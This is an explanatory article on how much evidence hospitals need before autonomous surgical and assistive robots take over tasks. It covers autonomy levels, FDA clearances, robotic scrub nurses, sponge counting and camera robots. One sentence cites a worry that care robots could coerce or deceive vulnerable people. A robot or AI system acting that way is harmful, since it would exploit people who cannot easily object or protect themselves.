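# Trust in autonomous surgical and assistive robots: what must be shown before they assist or operate

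## The operating team, its robots and the meaning of trust

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds, positions or moves a surgical instrument. With most of these robots, the surgeon sits at a console and mechanical arms beside the patient copy the surgeon's hand movements. Other robots hold the camera in keyhole surgery, mill bone or aim a biopsy needle. Laboratories are also building assistive robots for the operating room, such as the robotic scrub nurse, which recognises, passes and takes back instruments.

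The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared its first surgical robot, AESOP, in 1993. AESOP was an arm that held the camera and moved it at the surgeon's command. The da Vinci console system followed around 2000. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) credits systems like da Vinci with a major shift from manual keyhole surgery to robot-assisted surgery in urology, gynaecology and general surgery. These robots leave the choices to the surgeon. Some newer ones make a few choices themselves, so a hospital considering one has to decide which choices to hand over, and on what evidence.

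### Who does what in a gallbladder removal

Surgeons usually remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery, passing a camera and long thin instruments through small cuts in the abdomen. The anaesthetist puts the patient to sleep, relaxes the muscles and monitors breathing and circulation throughout, which takes some care because the surgeon inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide to make room to work. An assistant, often a trainee, holds the camera and pulls the gallbladder upwards to keep the tissue beneath it taut. The surgeon clears fat and scar from the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and from the artery that feeds it, then clips and cuts both. This is the dangerous step because the main bile duct runs close by and can look much like the cystic duct. Cutting the main bile duct by mistake causes an injury that may need major surgery to repair.

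The scrub nurse stands at the instrument table in a sterile gown and gloves, and prepares, passes, takes back and counts the instruments. A good scrub nurse has the clip applier loaded before the surgeon asks for it. The circulating nurse works outside the sterile area, fetches supplies, keeps the record and manages the room. Before the surgeon closes, the two nurses count swabs, needles and instruments together, since anything missing may be inside the patient. If keyhole instruments cannot control bleeding and the surgeon decides to open the abdomen, the circulating nurse brings the extra instruments, the scrub nurse lays them out in the order of likely use, and the anaesthetist prepares for blood loss.

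Much of the teamwork in surgery happens without words. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review by surgeons and engineers, most of them in London, describes how scrub nurses anticipate each surgeon's needs differently, using unspoken cues and a shared understanding of how the operation should go. A robot that passes the right instrument when the surgeon names it therefore does only part of the scrub nurse's job. The review also links poor, unstructured team communication to more complications and deaths after surgery.

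The surgeon makes most of the decisions during an operation and is responsible for the patient's safety, sharing that responsibility with the anaesthetist in some situations. Technology has already changed what the rest of the team can contribute. Until the 1980s, they could see little of the wound. The keyhole camera let everyone see what the surgeon saw, and nurses and assistants took on more. With console robots, the surgeon now sits away from the bedside, in da Vinci's case behind a closed viewer, while the assistant and scrub nurse stay beside the patient.

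### Automatic, autonomous and the six levels

Engineers grade how much of the planning, choosing and doing a robot does itself on a scale from 0 to 5. Yang and colleagues proposed it in the journal *Science Robotics* in 2017, with the levels for self-driving cars as their model. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, later sharpened the definitions with advice from surgeons:

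| Level | How surgeon and robot divide the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon plans and makes every movement without a robot | Gallbladder removal with hand-held keyhole instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement continuously; the robot steadies, guides or limits it | da Vinci, which copies the surgeon's hands |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon supplies the settings and selects a task; the robot carries it out | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet once the treatment map is complete |
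| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for the individual patient; the surgeon chooses or revises one; the robot carries it out | TSolution One, which mills bone in hip and knee surgery while the surgeon watches |
| 4, high-level autonomy | The robot selects the best plan; the surgeon approves it and supervises; the robot can finish even if the surgeon never steps in | No cleared system. It would plan a whole gallbladder removal, obtain one approval and complete it |
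| 5, full autonomy | The robot plans and operates without approval and copes with every complication | No cleared system. It would take a patient with gallstones from the scan to the closed wound |

Published autonomy gradings do not always agree. In their 2021 review *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues put da Vinci at level 0, because a machine that exactly repeats the surgeon's movements makes no decisions. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for operations without a robot, so they put da Vinci at level 1. Two figures for "the share of robots at level 1" are therefore comparable only if they use the same definitions.

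Attanasio and colleagues also distinguish "automatic" from "autonomous" behaviour. An automatic system follows a fixed plan and behaves predictably. It can make small corrections but fails if conditions change too much. An autonomous system responds to a large change by replanning its task. In a gallbladder removal, an arm would be automatic if it placed a clip at a point the surgeon had marked and allowed for a little movement from breathing. It would be autonomous if it identified the cystic duct, chose where to clip it, and chose again when the tissue tore. Lee and colleagues define level 2, "task autonomy", by preprogrammed actions, so much of what is given that label is automatic by this test.

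The line is harder to draw for camera robots. AESOP moved when the surgeon told it to. Maestro, a newer system from Moon Surgical, uses machine learning to recognise instruments in the picture and moves the camera by itself to keep one of them centred, according to FDA official Heather Agler's presentation to military health researchers (Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*). The surgeon chooses which instrument to follow, but the robot decides where the camera points from second to second, a decision the assistant used to make in the gallbladder operation. This is a delegated decision, meaning a choice that the robot makes and acts on without a person approving that particular choice.

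Even a surgeon who approves the overall plan delegates some decisions to the robot. For example, a level 3 hair transplant robot aligns its tool to each follicle and adjusts when the patient moves, without a surgeon approving each alignment.

A high level does not mean a high risk, because risk depends on the procedure, as Lee and colleagues caution. In their data, extracting hair follicles ranks at level 3, while cutting beside the main bile duct with da Vinci ranks at level 1. The scale also fits assistants badly, because it describes how a surgeon and a robot share surgical actions. A robotic scrub nurse that predicted the next instrument and offered it unasked would make many delegated decisions without touching the patient. Hospitals can use the level as a first description of a robot, but it is a poor guide to how much evidence to demand.

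### What the FDA had cleared by 2023, and since

Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's databases for surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023 and identified 49 systems from 37,981 records. Forty-two of them (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. They found none at level 4 or 5.

The three level 3 systems do narrow jobs. TSolution One plans and mills bone. The iSR'obot Mona Lisa proposes a pattern of prostate biopsies, which the urologist can change, and then positions the needle guide and stopper. The ARTAS iX maps hair follicles on the scalp and lines up the harvesting tool. Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, and follicles are visible. The prostate is softer, but the robot only aims a needle at it. Freeing a gallbladder from the liver is different because the tissue stretches, bleeds and changes shape with every pull. In 2021, Attanasio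 and colleagues still considered planning for soft tissue an open challenge, partly because such tissue is hard to model.

Level 3 robots already existed by then. The FDA first cleared Mona Lisa and ARTAS in 2011 and TSolution One in 2015. The growth during the review period was in level 2, with new systems from 2017 onwards.

The review has weaknesses. A single researcher screened the records, using manufacturers' websites as well as FDA documents, and the team graded each robot by its most autonomous function, even if that function was a small part of its work. The makers of three robots, including ARTAS, advertised machine learning that the FDA's summary documents did not mention. The review also left out robots for radiotherapy and focused ultrasound, which need no incision. None of this undermines the main finding that nearly all cleared robots worked under a surgeon's continuous control,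 but only seven systems were above level 1, so regrading one or two would visibly change the percentages.

Those figures are now dated. In December 2026 the FDA held a two-day workshop on robots with autonomous or remote-control capabilities. *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, gives the agency's total as more than 50 authorised robotic systems. This total is not directly comparable with the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues counted, so the difference does not show how many have arrived since. Lee and colleagues included only robots cleared in their nine-year window and used their own definition, whereas the FDA's figure is a round one that may rest on another definition. The FDA's total also does not show whether the share at level 3 has grown.

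In July 2026 the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, a robot built into the operating table, for general surgery, including appendix removal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, describes a steady stream of such launches, many of them aimed at da Vinci's maker, Intuitive. The draft guidance still uses the term "robotically assisted surgical devices", although some systems on the market no longer fit it. Lee and colleagues explain that the FDA has preferred this wording since 2015 to stress that the surgeon directly controls every movement.

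### Trust, trustworthiness and calibrated trust

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a robot for a task in which its failure could do harm. A robot's trustworthiness is how reliably it does a stated task under stated conditions. Trust is calibrated when a person's reliance on the robot matches its trustworthiness.

The "stated conditions" matter because a robot's accuracy can change during an operation. Suppose a robotic scrub nurse picks the right instrument 99 times in 100 from a clean tray, but only 85 times in 100 once blood covers the handles. A surgeon with calibrated trust would check each instrument more carefully after the bleeding starts. One who relied on an overall average of, say, 95 in 100 would be needlessly wary early in the operation and careless later, when a wrong instrument could do the most harm. The robot's accuracy at picking instruments also doesn't show whether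 it can do a different task, such as telling the cystic duct from the main bile duct.

Agler lists errors in both directions among the risks of autonomous devices. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output or action over one's own correct judgement. For example, researchers have built software that marks safe and dangerous zones for cutting on the video of a gallbladder removal. Automation bias could lead a surgeon who correctly suspects that the structure on the screen is the main bile duct to cut it anyway because the software has marked the area as safe.

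Too little reliance, which Agler calls automation rejection, does less visible damage. A surgeon might distrust a camera robot that reliably keeps the instruments in view, override it every minute and finally give the camera back to the assistant. Nobody is harmed, but the assistant has one hand fewer for holding the gallbladder, and any benefit the robot offered is lost.

How much harm these mistakes do depends on the task. When a robot aims the camera badly, the surgeon loses a few seconds correcting it. But Agler also warns that a machine's error may take effect before anyone can interrupt it. Taking back control after a robot has cut the wrong duct does not restore the duct, so trust in a cutting robot has to be about right before the cut.

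### Phantom, ex vivo and in vivo

A trustworthiness figure also depends on what the robot was tested on. A phantom is an artificial model, such as a silicone liver and gallbladder. Engineers can run hundreds of trials on identical copies and measure every error exactly, but silicone does not bleed or tear as tissue does. Ex vivo testing uses tissue outside a living body, such as a pig's liver and gallbladder from a slaughterhouse. The texture is real and the anatomy varies between specimens, but there is no blood pressure or breathing, and a misplaced clip has no consequences.

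In vivo testing takes place in a living animal or person. An anaesthetised pig breathes and bleeds, so testing a robot on one can show whether it still works when the target moves or blood covers the view. But the pig is usually young and healthy, while patients can have inflamed gallbladders, scars from earlier operations and unusual ducts. Some injuries also become apparent only days after surgery. Because "in vivo" covers both pigs and patients, readers can conclude little from the term unless the testers say which they used.

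News that a robot has "removed a gallbladder" could refer to any of these settings. The experimental autonomous gallbladder removal that *Evolving surgical teams* lists, for example, took place ex vivo, in pig tissue. Permission to sell a robot also doesn't guarantee that anyone tested it in patients first. Lee and colleagues found clinical testing data for only 19 of their 49 systems: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1. Most of the 49 reached the market through a route in which the maker uses non-clinical tests to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

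## Deciding which tasks a robot may take over

A hospital should base the amount of evidence it demands more on the consequences of a wrong choice than on the robot's level of autonomy. It cannot assess those consequences for a whole role such as "scrub nurse" or "surgeon", because each role covers dozens of choices in a single operation, and a robot may be fit to make only some of them. The hospital therefore has to split the role into individual decisions to delegate, each small enough that someone can describe what a mistake would look like.

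### The sorting method

Handing a surgeon a clip applier involves at least four decisions: whether the surgeon will want it next, which object on the tray it is, whether it is still sterile, and when to let go. Offering the applier too early wastes a few seconds, but offering one that has touched something unsterile can cause an infection that nobody notices until the patient is at home.

Five questions help to sort such decisions:

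- How severe is the worst harm that a wrong choice could plausibly cause?
- Can anyone reverse it?
- How long do people have to correct the mistake before it causes harm?
- Would anyone notice the mistake in that time?
- Does the robot have a safe state, meaning a condition it can enter on failure without adding harm?

The list leaves out how often the robot errs because nobody knows that before testing. The tasks have to be sorted first, since the purpose of sorting them is to decide how much testing to do.

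Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake, because a person can stop an error from harming the patient only if they notice it, have time to act and are able to intervene. If any of these is missing, the patient depends entirely on the robot choosing correctly, and the more severe the possible harm, the more reliable the robot has to be. The question about a safe state covers a different case, in which someone detects a fault and the robot has to stop. Formal hazard analysis is far more detailed, but a hospital can use this quick version to decide where to focus its effort.

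### Why surgery scores badly

Most machines that work close to people are safer because a person whose sleeve catches will shout or pull away. A patient under general anaesthetic can do neither, and cannot point out that the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee, so the surgeon's colleagues have to notice such problems for the patient. In *Expanding the non-technical skills vocabulary of operating room nurses*, Sirevåg, Tjoflåt and Hansen (2023) collected written accounts from 96 Norwegian nurses, one of whom described checking throughout an operation whether the patient's leg had slipped off the table.

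Surgeons cannot undo a wrong cut, and repairing it may require a second operation with its own risks. Anatomy also differs from one patient to the next. *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) reports that clinicians and engineers at a December 2025 workshop in Indianapolis expected robots to take over camera control, bone cutting, needle placement and stitching along a set path fairly soon, but cutting through soft tissue and controlling bleeding much later. These forecasts are only informed opinion from half-hour group discussions, but they fit the short list of level 3 robots that the FDA has cleared.

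Stopping safely is also difficult. A factory robot can usually freeze when something goes wrong. But if a surgical robot freezes while its gripper is holding a bleeding artery closed, it must either keep gripping, which may starve the tissue beyond it of blood, or let go, which restarts the bleeding. The same arm may have had a safe state two minutes earlier, before anyone had cut anything. The manufacturer therefore needs to answer the fifth question for each step of the operation, rather than once for the whole robot.

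### What a scrub nurse decides

*Thinking ahead of the surgeon* (2011) drew on interviews with 25 scrub nurses and nine surgeons at four Scottish hospitals to identify the mental and social skills scrub nurses need. These include situational awareness, communication, teamwork and coping with stress. A robot that recognises and grips instruments has none of these skills by default, and how much that matters depends on the decision.

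Anticipating the next instrument is among the safer decisions to delegate, because the surgeon usually notices a wrong prediction at once and asks for something else. Nurses anticipate partly by watching the surgeon's body. In *Nurse–surgeon object transfer*, Korkiakangas, Weldon and colleagues (2014) observed 20 operations at a British teaching hospital and closely analysed 225 minutes of video. Passing an instrument took less than a second when the nurse stood near the surgeon and followed the surgeon's movements, and longer when the nurse stood further back and didn't follow them. In *Robotic scrub nurse to anticipate surgical instruments based on real-time laparoscopic video analysis*, Wagner, Jourdan and colleagues (2024) built a robot that instead predicts the next instrument from the laparoscopic video of a gallbladder removal.

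A delay of a few seconds matters mainly when there is a complication. During cataract surgery, for example, the gel that fills the eye sometimes pushes forward into the wound. *The importance of the perioperative nurse* describes nurses who start preparing the equipment to remove the gel as soon as it appears, before the surgeon asks. Delay may also matter more with console robots, because an assistant has to take one instrument out of the robot's arm before inserting the next. Nurses quoted in *Team members’ reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* considered thinking ahead more important in robot-assisted surgery than in other operations.

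Good scrub nurses also know when a request is wrong. *The impact of intraoperative non-technical skills training on scrub practitioners' self-efficacy*, a randomised trial, used a training video in which a surgeon closing the abdomen asks for the wrong instrument and the scrub practitioner hands it over. The trainers present this as poor performance. A voice-controlled robot that did the same would pass a speech recognition test, so passing that test doesn't show that a robot can recognise a wrong request.

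Passing an instrument is harder than it looks because much of it happens by touch. *Assisting during microsurgery* tells nurses to keep their fingers off the part of the handle that the surgeon will hold. If the surgeon is looking through a microscope, the nurse touches that part to the surgeon's thumb or index finger so the surgeon can feel when to take hold. A robot taking over this task would have to decide when to let go. Letting go too early would drop the instrument, possibly onto the patient, and letting go too late would pull on the surgeon's hand just before delicate work.

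Maintaining sterility is harder to delegate, even though much of the work looks like tidying. The nurses in the study by Sirevåg and colleagues inspect every instrument for damage and residue, and separate those that have touched bowel or an abscess from the rest. One nurse refused to hand over more instruments until an impatient surgeon let the team restore a sterile field. If a robot gripper brushed against an unsterile drape, it might leave no visible trace, and any infection would appear days later with nothing to connect it to the robot. Nobody could catch the mistake in time unless the robot detected the contact.

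### The sponge count

Counting looks like the most clerical part of operating room nursing. In *Video transcript*, from an NHS Scotland film about the job, two nurses count the scissors, forceps and other items on the tray aloud, one at a time. They also read out the expiry date of each supply the circulating nurse brings.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 119 reports of objects left inside patients in 2024, according to its *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025). Sponges accounted for 40 of them, and 43% of the cases involved severe harm, most of it temporary. STITCHES's *The burden of retained foreign objects after surgery* (2026) summarises a comparison of 288 affected patients with 28,800 similar ones. Of the affected patients, 41.7% had complications and 26.0% had to return to hospital, compared with 21.5% and 7.5% of the others. Death rates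 were about the same. Some of that gap may exist because teams lose track of sponges in operations that are already going badly. Even so, a miscount can clearly do serious harm, and if the wrong count happens to match the expected number, the team has no reason to search for a missing sponge.

To count sponges, a robot must first separate wet, tangled cloth. *SurgeCount* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small robot arms on a tabletop with sponges stained with red ink. The arms had to lift three sponges from a pile, one at a time, and place them in numbered slots. They completed 12 of 20 counts, against 3 of 20 for the best of four rival methods. Gripping was the weak point. An arm trying to pick up a sponge by its visible marker thread succeeded in 54% of attempts, and the system completed as many counts as it did by detecting failures and trying again.

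A completed count that is wrong is more dangerous than the eight incomplete ones, because if a robot stalls in front of a nurse, the nurse finishes the count by hand. Some of the rival methods did pick up two sponges together, which can lead to a wrong count. If the robot counts two sponges as one at the end of the operation, the total comes up short and the team searches for a sponge that isn't missing. If it does so at the start, the record is one too low, and the final count can match it while a sponge is still in the patient. Kim and colleagues intend their system for the final count, where this mistake causes delay rather than injury.

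### Speaking up

Scrub nurses sometimes keep patients safe by refusing to proceed. One of the Norwegian nurses would not give a heart surgeon sutures because a gauze was missing. The surgeon was annoyed but eventually found the gauze behind the heart. Another nurse met a patient listed for an amputation and remembered that it had already been done earlier that week. The surgeon had copied the old request. A third admitted taking part in the wrong operation after a badly run "time-out", the pause in which the team confirms the patient and the procedure. These accounts come from volunteers with an average of 24 years' experience. They illustrate what nurses sometimes prevent but can't be used to estimate how often.

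Hospitals treat speaking up as part of the job. *Communication as a non‐technical skill in the operating room* describes a rating scale for scrub practitioners that includes acting assertively. *Evolving surgical teams* warns that a surgeon who ignores colleagues' concerns can cause a catastrophe. Speaking up may become more necessary with console robots because, as *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* points out, the surgeon cannot see the table, the patient and the team clearly and relies on others to notice problems.

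If engineers programmed a robot to withhold sutures until the count was right, they would be delegating the decision to refuse. Refusing would be the wrong decision if the patient were bleeding and needed the suture immediately. The heart surgeon's nurse knew that the patient could wait. Until a robot can judge whether a patient can wait, it should raise the alarm and let a person decide whether to refuse. That person still has to follow the operation closely enough to make the decision.

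### Four decisions compared

The table applies the five questions to four decisions in a gallbladder removal.

| Decision | Worst plausible harm | Reversible? | Time to correct | Would others notice? | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching a supply | The team uses a wrong or expired item, or waits for the right one during bleeding | Yes, until someone uses the item | Usually minutes | Yes, if a nurse reads the label aloud | Stop away from the sterile area; a person fetches the item |
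| Passing a scalpel | A deep cut to a hand, or a blade dropped on the patient | No, though most cuts heal | Less than a second | Yes, but too late | Hold the blade still, out of reach; none once the grip opens |
| Moving the camera | Usually a lost view; an injury if the view shifts during a cut | The view, yes; the injury, no | Seconds, or almost none during a cut | Yes, everyone watches the same screen | Hold still |
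| Clipping the cystic duct | A clip across the main bile duct, and then a cut | A clip sometimes; a cut never | Until the surgeon or robot cuts | Often not, because the ducts can look alike | Withdraw before the clip closes; afterwards it depends on bleeding |

Fetching supplies rates best and is a sensible place to start. *RoboAssist* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that collects supplies and moves them across a separate handover table, with controls that regulate its movement near the surgeon and, as a last resort, override its whole body. Fetching's good rating on visibility depends on a nurse still reading the label, so the rating would no longer apply if a hospital automated the fetching and dropped that check.

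A mistake in passing a scalpel does less harm than clipping the wrong duct, but it leaves people no time to intervene. Changing the task may solve this problem. If the robot lays the scalpel in a tray and the surgeon picks it up, the two never hold it at the same time, so the robot doesn't have to decide when to let go. But the surgeon may have to look away from the wound to pick it up.

The camera row has two answers in several places because the danger depends on when the camera moves. If the robot held the camera still during every cut, most of the second answer would no longer apply, and testers could concentrate on whether the robot reliably recognises that a cut is under way.

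Clipping a duct is a poor candidate for a robot to take over because the critical mistake, choosing the wrong duct, happens before the robot moves. The robot can then place the clip with perfect accuracy, and the picture on the screen may look entirely normal. It helps to divide the task so that the surgeon identifies the duct and the robot only places the clip. This requires much less evidence that the robot can identify anatomy, provided the surgeon checks the duct and does not simply accept a structure the robot has highlighted.

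### Robots that dress, feed or lift people

A robot that helps someone into a shirt also touches a vulnerable person, but in most respects this task is safer to hand over than surgery. If the sleeve twists an arm, the person can complain or pull the arm back. A person being fed by a robot can close their mouth. The harm can still be serious, since choking on food can kill within minutes, but the person being helped is best placed to notice a mistake. Lifting is closer to surgery, because a hoist that stops halfway leaves someone hanging in the air. Its safe state therefore has to include a way of lowering them.

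Personal care is risky enough that hospitals need to review it carefully before assigning it to a robot. Falls were the most commonly reported event in the Joint Commission's 2024 data, with 776 reports and 51 deaths, and 31% of the falls happened while the patient was walking. Because hospitals report voluntarily, these numbers cannot show that falls are more frequent than surgical accidents, but they do show that a robot that only walks beside a frail person could be involved in a death.

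In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) worked with 23 residents, staff, relatives and bystanders to study plans for a robot that would remind nursing home residents about therapy and guide them there. They also describe earlier focus groups in which older people and carers ranked a person's autonomy above other values, except where safety was at risk. This suggests that a care robot should usually stop when the person says no. A surgical patient can refuse only before the operation, so they cannot change their mind if something unexpected happens during it.

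The contrast depends on the person being able to object. Someone with advanced dementia may resist help they need, or fail to resist when something hurts. A person with paralysis may not feel a trapped arm. Hesketh (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in healthcare*, also raises the worry that care robots could coerce or deceive vulnerable people. The hospital has to answer the questions again for these users, and the answers may be closer to those for an anaesthetised patient. Even when a patient is awake, staff may not act on their pain. One of the Norwegian nurses asked a surgeon to give more local anaesthetic to an awake patient in pain, and the surgeon, busy with the procedure, was reluctant.

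### "As good as a human"

These requirements may seem too strict, given that human teams make terrible mistakes too. The Dallas Morning News found at least 200 reports a year from Texas hospitals of "never events", such as operating on the wrong patient or leaving an object inside one, according to Texas Public Radio's *New investigation reveals hundreds of Texans have suffered from potentially deadly surgical mistakes* (2026). On this view, if a robot does a task as well as a person, patients are no worse off and hospitals short of nurses get help. Demanding more than human performance would then protect nobody and keep a useful machine out of the operating room.

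Participants at Wachs's workshop, discussing surgery in remote places and war zones, observed that society forgives human error under stress but expects near-perfection from robots. They thought a single visible failure might lead people to reject a robot even if it had a better record than surgeons. If the robot's record really is better, rejecting it would harm patients' health.

It is hard to establish whether a robot that counts surgical items makes operations safer. Estimates of how often teams leave an item in a patient range from about 1 in 5,500 operations to 1 in 18,000, and voluntary reports cannot settle which is right. *Improving surgical safety through reporting, monitoring and learning* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an investigation by England's health safety body into how existing monitoring systems share and use the data they collect. Even a firm figure for human teams would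 not solve the problem, because a robot that completes *n* operations without an error could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing directly that the robot does no worse than 1 in 5,500 would therefore take around 16,500 operations without a retained object. Testers can learn faster from miscounts that someone catches, which are more common, but they then have to argue that fewer miscounts mean fewer injuries.

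Hospitals don't ask a new nurse for 16,500 clean operations, but there are reasons to ask more of a robot. Human abilities tend to come together. A nurse who has trained for years and counts sponges well during a routine operation will probably also notice smoke, recognise a torn glove and know that a gauze can be hidden behind the heart. Nobody can assume that of a robot that has learned to separate sponges on a table. A robot's errors may also spread more widely. Hesketh notes that mistakes in such systems can be hard to spot and can repeat at scale. One software fault could affect every hospital that uses the software, whereas a nurse's bad habit affects only that nurse's work. The manufacturer could correct the fault everywhere at once, but only after someone had found it.

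These replies justify demanding more proof, but not better performance. A hospital might reasonably accept a robot that moves the camera slightly worse than a good assistant, because everyone can see its mistakes and the assistant gains a free hand. Matching a competent surgeon would be a fair standard for clipping the duct, if anyone could show that a robot met it.

The comparison also has to cover everything the replaced person did. Suppose a robot passes instruments as accurately as a scrub nurse, and the hospital removes the nurse. The robot matches the nurse at passing instruments, but nobody is left at the instrument table to ask about missing gauze. A fair test would compare patient injuries under the whole team with the nurse and the whole team with the robot, including injuries from surgeons' mistakes that the nurse would have caught.

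## Testing a robot that assists

Testers first need to find out how often a robot does its own job properly and what happens when it fails. Comparing patient injuries between whole surgical teams has to come last because it takes so many operations. Engineers have worked for many years on robots that pass instruments or hold the camera. More recently, they have tried humanoid robots, which have two arms and two legs, in a wider range of operating room work.

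### How a robotic scrub nurse works

A robotic scrub nurse that acts unprompted goes through five steps. After the surgeon clips the cystic duct, for example, the software recognises the phase of the operation from the video and predicts that the surgeon will want scissors next. The robot then picks the scissors off the tray, hands them over and takes back the clip applier.

Errors build up over this sequence. A robot that chooses the wrong instrument will deliver the wrong one, even if it grasps it perfectly. If each of the five steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A 95% success rate on one step is therefore weak evidence of how well the robot performs the whole task.

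The robot that Wagner and colleagues built in Munich does the first two steps with software trained on recordings of real gallbladder removals. One network labels each video frame with the phase of the operation, the instruments in view and the surgeon's action. Two others locate the instruments and organs. A fourth network tracks these outputs over time and predicts the next instrument, separately for the left and right working ports, the tubes through which the surgeon's instruments enter the abdomen. The software then checks the prediction against a table of the instruments that belong in each phase.

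The prediction must also be well timed. The arm is slower than a nurse, so it must start moving before the surgeon has finished with the old instrument. The team accepted predictions made from six seconds before the old instrument left the camera's view until one second after. They counted predictions in an earlier resting period as errors, because a premature movement would delay the correct one.

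Wagner and colleagues report that the software anticipated 71.54% of the instruments. Strictly, this figure is an F1 score, which penalises both missed instruments and false predictions:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false + missed)

The software predicted 70.3% of the instruments that the surgeons needed, and 77.2% of its predictions were right. The eight test operations averaged 24 instrument changes, so a surgeon would still have had to ask for about seven instruments in each. The test used recordings of those operations, and the team showed the robot itself only in a simulated operation.

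The score also varied widely between instruments. It was 96% for the grasper in the left port, which surgeons change rarely and at predictable moments. It was 34% for scissors, partly because surgeons place a varying number of clips before cutting. The lowest score, 17%, was for the irrigator in the right port, which surgeons use when there is bleeding or smoke. They needed it there only three times in the eight operations, too few for a meaningful estimate.

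The software did worst during bleeding, when a delay matters most, which weakens the case for letting it anticipate what comes next. A hospital should therefore ask for separate results for complications. It should also test the software on operations performed there. The Munich surgeons, for example, routinely insert a drain at the end of a gallbladder removal, and the software learned to predict one, but not all hospitals follow that practice.

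A robot that waits for a request doesn't have to predict. *Humanoid robots in the operating room* (Kernbach, Brat and colleagues, 2026) cites an older robot, Quirubot, that recognised 27 instruments with more than 98% accuracy and 82 spoken commands with 94.2% success under controlled conditions. With 94.2% success, it would still misunderstand one or two spoken requests in an operation with 24 instrument changes. Surgeons can also make requests with their eyes. In *An eye-tracking based robotic scrub nurse* (Ezzat, Kogkas and colleagues, 2021), surgeons removed and rejoined sections of pig colon in a simulated operating room, wearing eye-tracking glasses and choosing each instrument by fixing their gaze on a screen. This leaves the hands free, but the surgeon has to look away from the wound.

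*Scalpel, please* (Riener, Hjalmarson and Luo, 2025) reviewed how surgeons communicate with robotic scrub nurses. It found that surgeons mainly use gesture, voice and gaze, and that the robots communicate little in return. If a robot searches silently for missing scissors, the surgeon is left waiting without knowing why, whereas a human nurse would say they were missing so the surgeon could ask for something else. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the robot announce its prediction before it hands anything over, so the surgeon has a chance to correct it.

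### Grasping, handing over and taking back

Surgical instruments are hard to grasp because they are shiny, overlap on the tray and become slippery with blood. *Towards Autonomous Instrument Tray Assembly for Sterile Processing Applications* (2026) describes a robot with an easier job, arranging instruments in trays before an operation. Its trays had far fewer collisions and displaced instruments than trays packed by hand. But its picker can't yet open and close instruments, or handle titanium or plastic ones, which are not magnetic. Keyhole instruments also need a suitable gripper. Wagner, Kolb and colleagues point out in *Versatile end effector for laparoscopic robotic scrub nurse* (2023) that most earlier designs were for open surgery.

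A robot can use a force sensor to detect the surgeon's pull on an instrument and decide when to release it, but a drape caught on the handle may also pull. Testers should include such false signals, because a robot that passes every handover to an attentive engineer may still drop an instrument when someone bumps its arm.

Riener and colleagues judged the handover itself sound. They found bigger gaps before and after it, because current robots cannot manage enough different instruments or take them back. Taking an instrument back is harder than giving it, since the surgeon may hold it out at any angle, with tissue stuck to it. Kernbach and colleagues describe an older robot, Penelope, that retrieves instruments as well as delivering them, so the problem can be solved. Until robots can do this reliably, somebody has to stand at the table to receive, wipe and account for every instrument, and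 the hospital saves much less of the scrub nurse's time than it would expect from the handover figures.

Engineers at Tokyo Women's Medical University in Japan built a third-generation scrub nurse robot that does more than hand over instruments. It detects when the surgeon withdraws one, brings the next and inserts its tip into the port. *Enhancing surgical efficiency with an automated scrub nurse robot* reports that users looked away from the operation for an average of 0.41 seconds per exchange, compared with 1.47 seconds with the second-generation robot. In these laboratory tests, stand-ins played the surgeon. The team observed human scrub nurses in real operations, so any difference between the robot and the nurses could be partly due to the setting.

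Saving a second of the surgeon's attention at each exchange is useful, but having the robot insert the instrument adds risk. A surgeon can refuse a wrong instrument that a robot holds out. Once the tip is in the port, the instrument has to be withdrawn, and if it goes in too far it could injure an organ outside the camera's view. A test of this robot should therefore record how deep the tip goes and whether the surgeon can see it, as well as how long the surgeon looks away.

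### Robots that hold the camera

The simplest autonomous camera robots keep the surgeon's instruments centred in the picture, as Maestro does. Some newer ones recognise the phase of the operation and choose a view to suit it, and others respond to speech or gestures. These robots can follow the wrong instrument or lose it behind smoke. They can also follow the right instrument when the surgeon wants to look elsewhere, such as at the tissue they will cut next.

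Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist surgeons autonomously in keyhole surgery. About 70% of the studies dealt with guiding the camera. The rest covered jobs such as pulling tissue taut, helping with stitches and sucking away blood. Most reported benefits for the surgeon. In one trial with ten users, a camera robot that changed its behaviour with the phase of the task cut task time by a quarter. In another study, on tissue outside the body, the operation took about as long as usual, but the instruments spent less time out of view.

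Of the evaluations, 62% used phantoms, 19% used simulations and 19% used ex vivo tissue. None took place in vivo. This is partly because the review's rules called for evidence from simulations, phantoms or ex vivo procedures and did not mention in vivo tests, so the gap doesn't prove that nobody has tested such robots in living patients. But many of the benefits in these 32 studies come from simple exercises, such as moving small objects from place to place.

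Many papers in the field also fail to report anything on human factors, meaning how the robot affected the people working with it. The reviewers rejected 41 of the 96 papers they read in full for this reason, more than they included.

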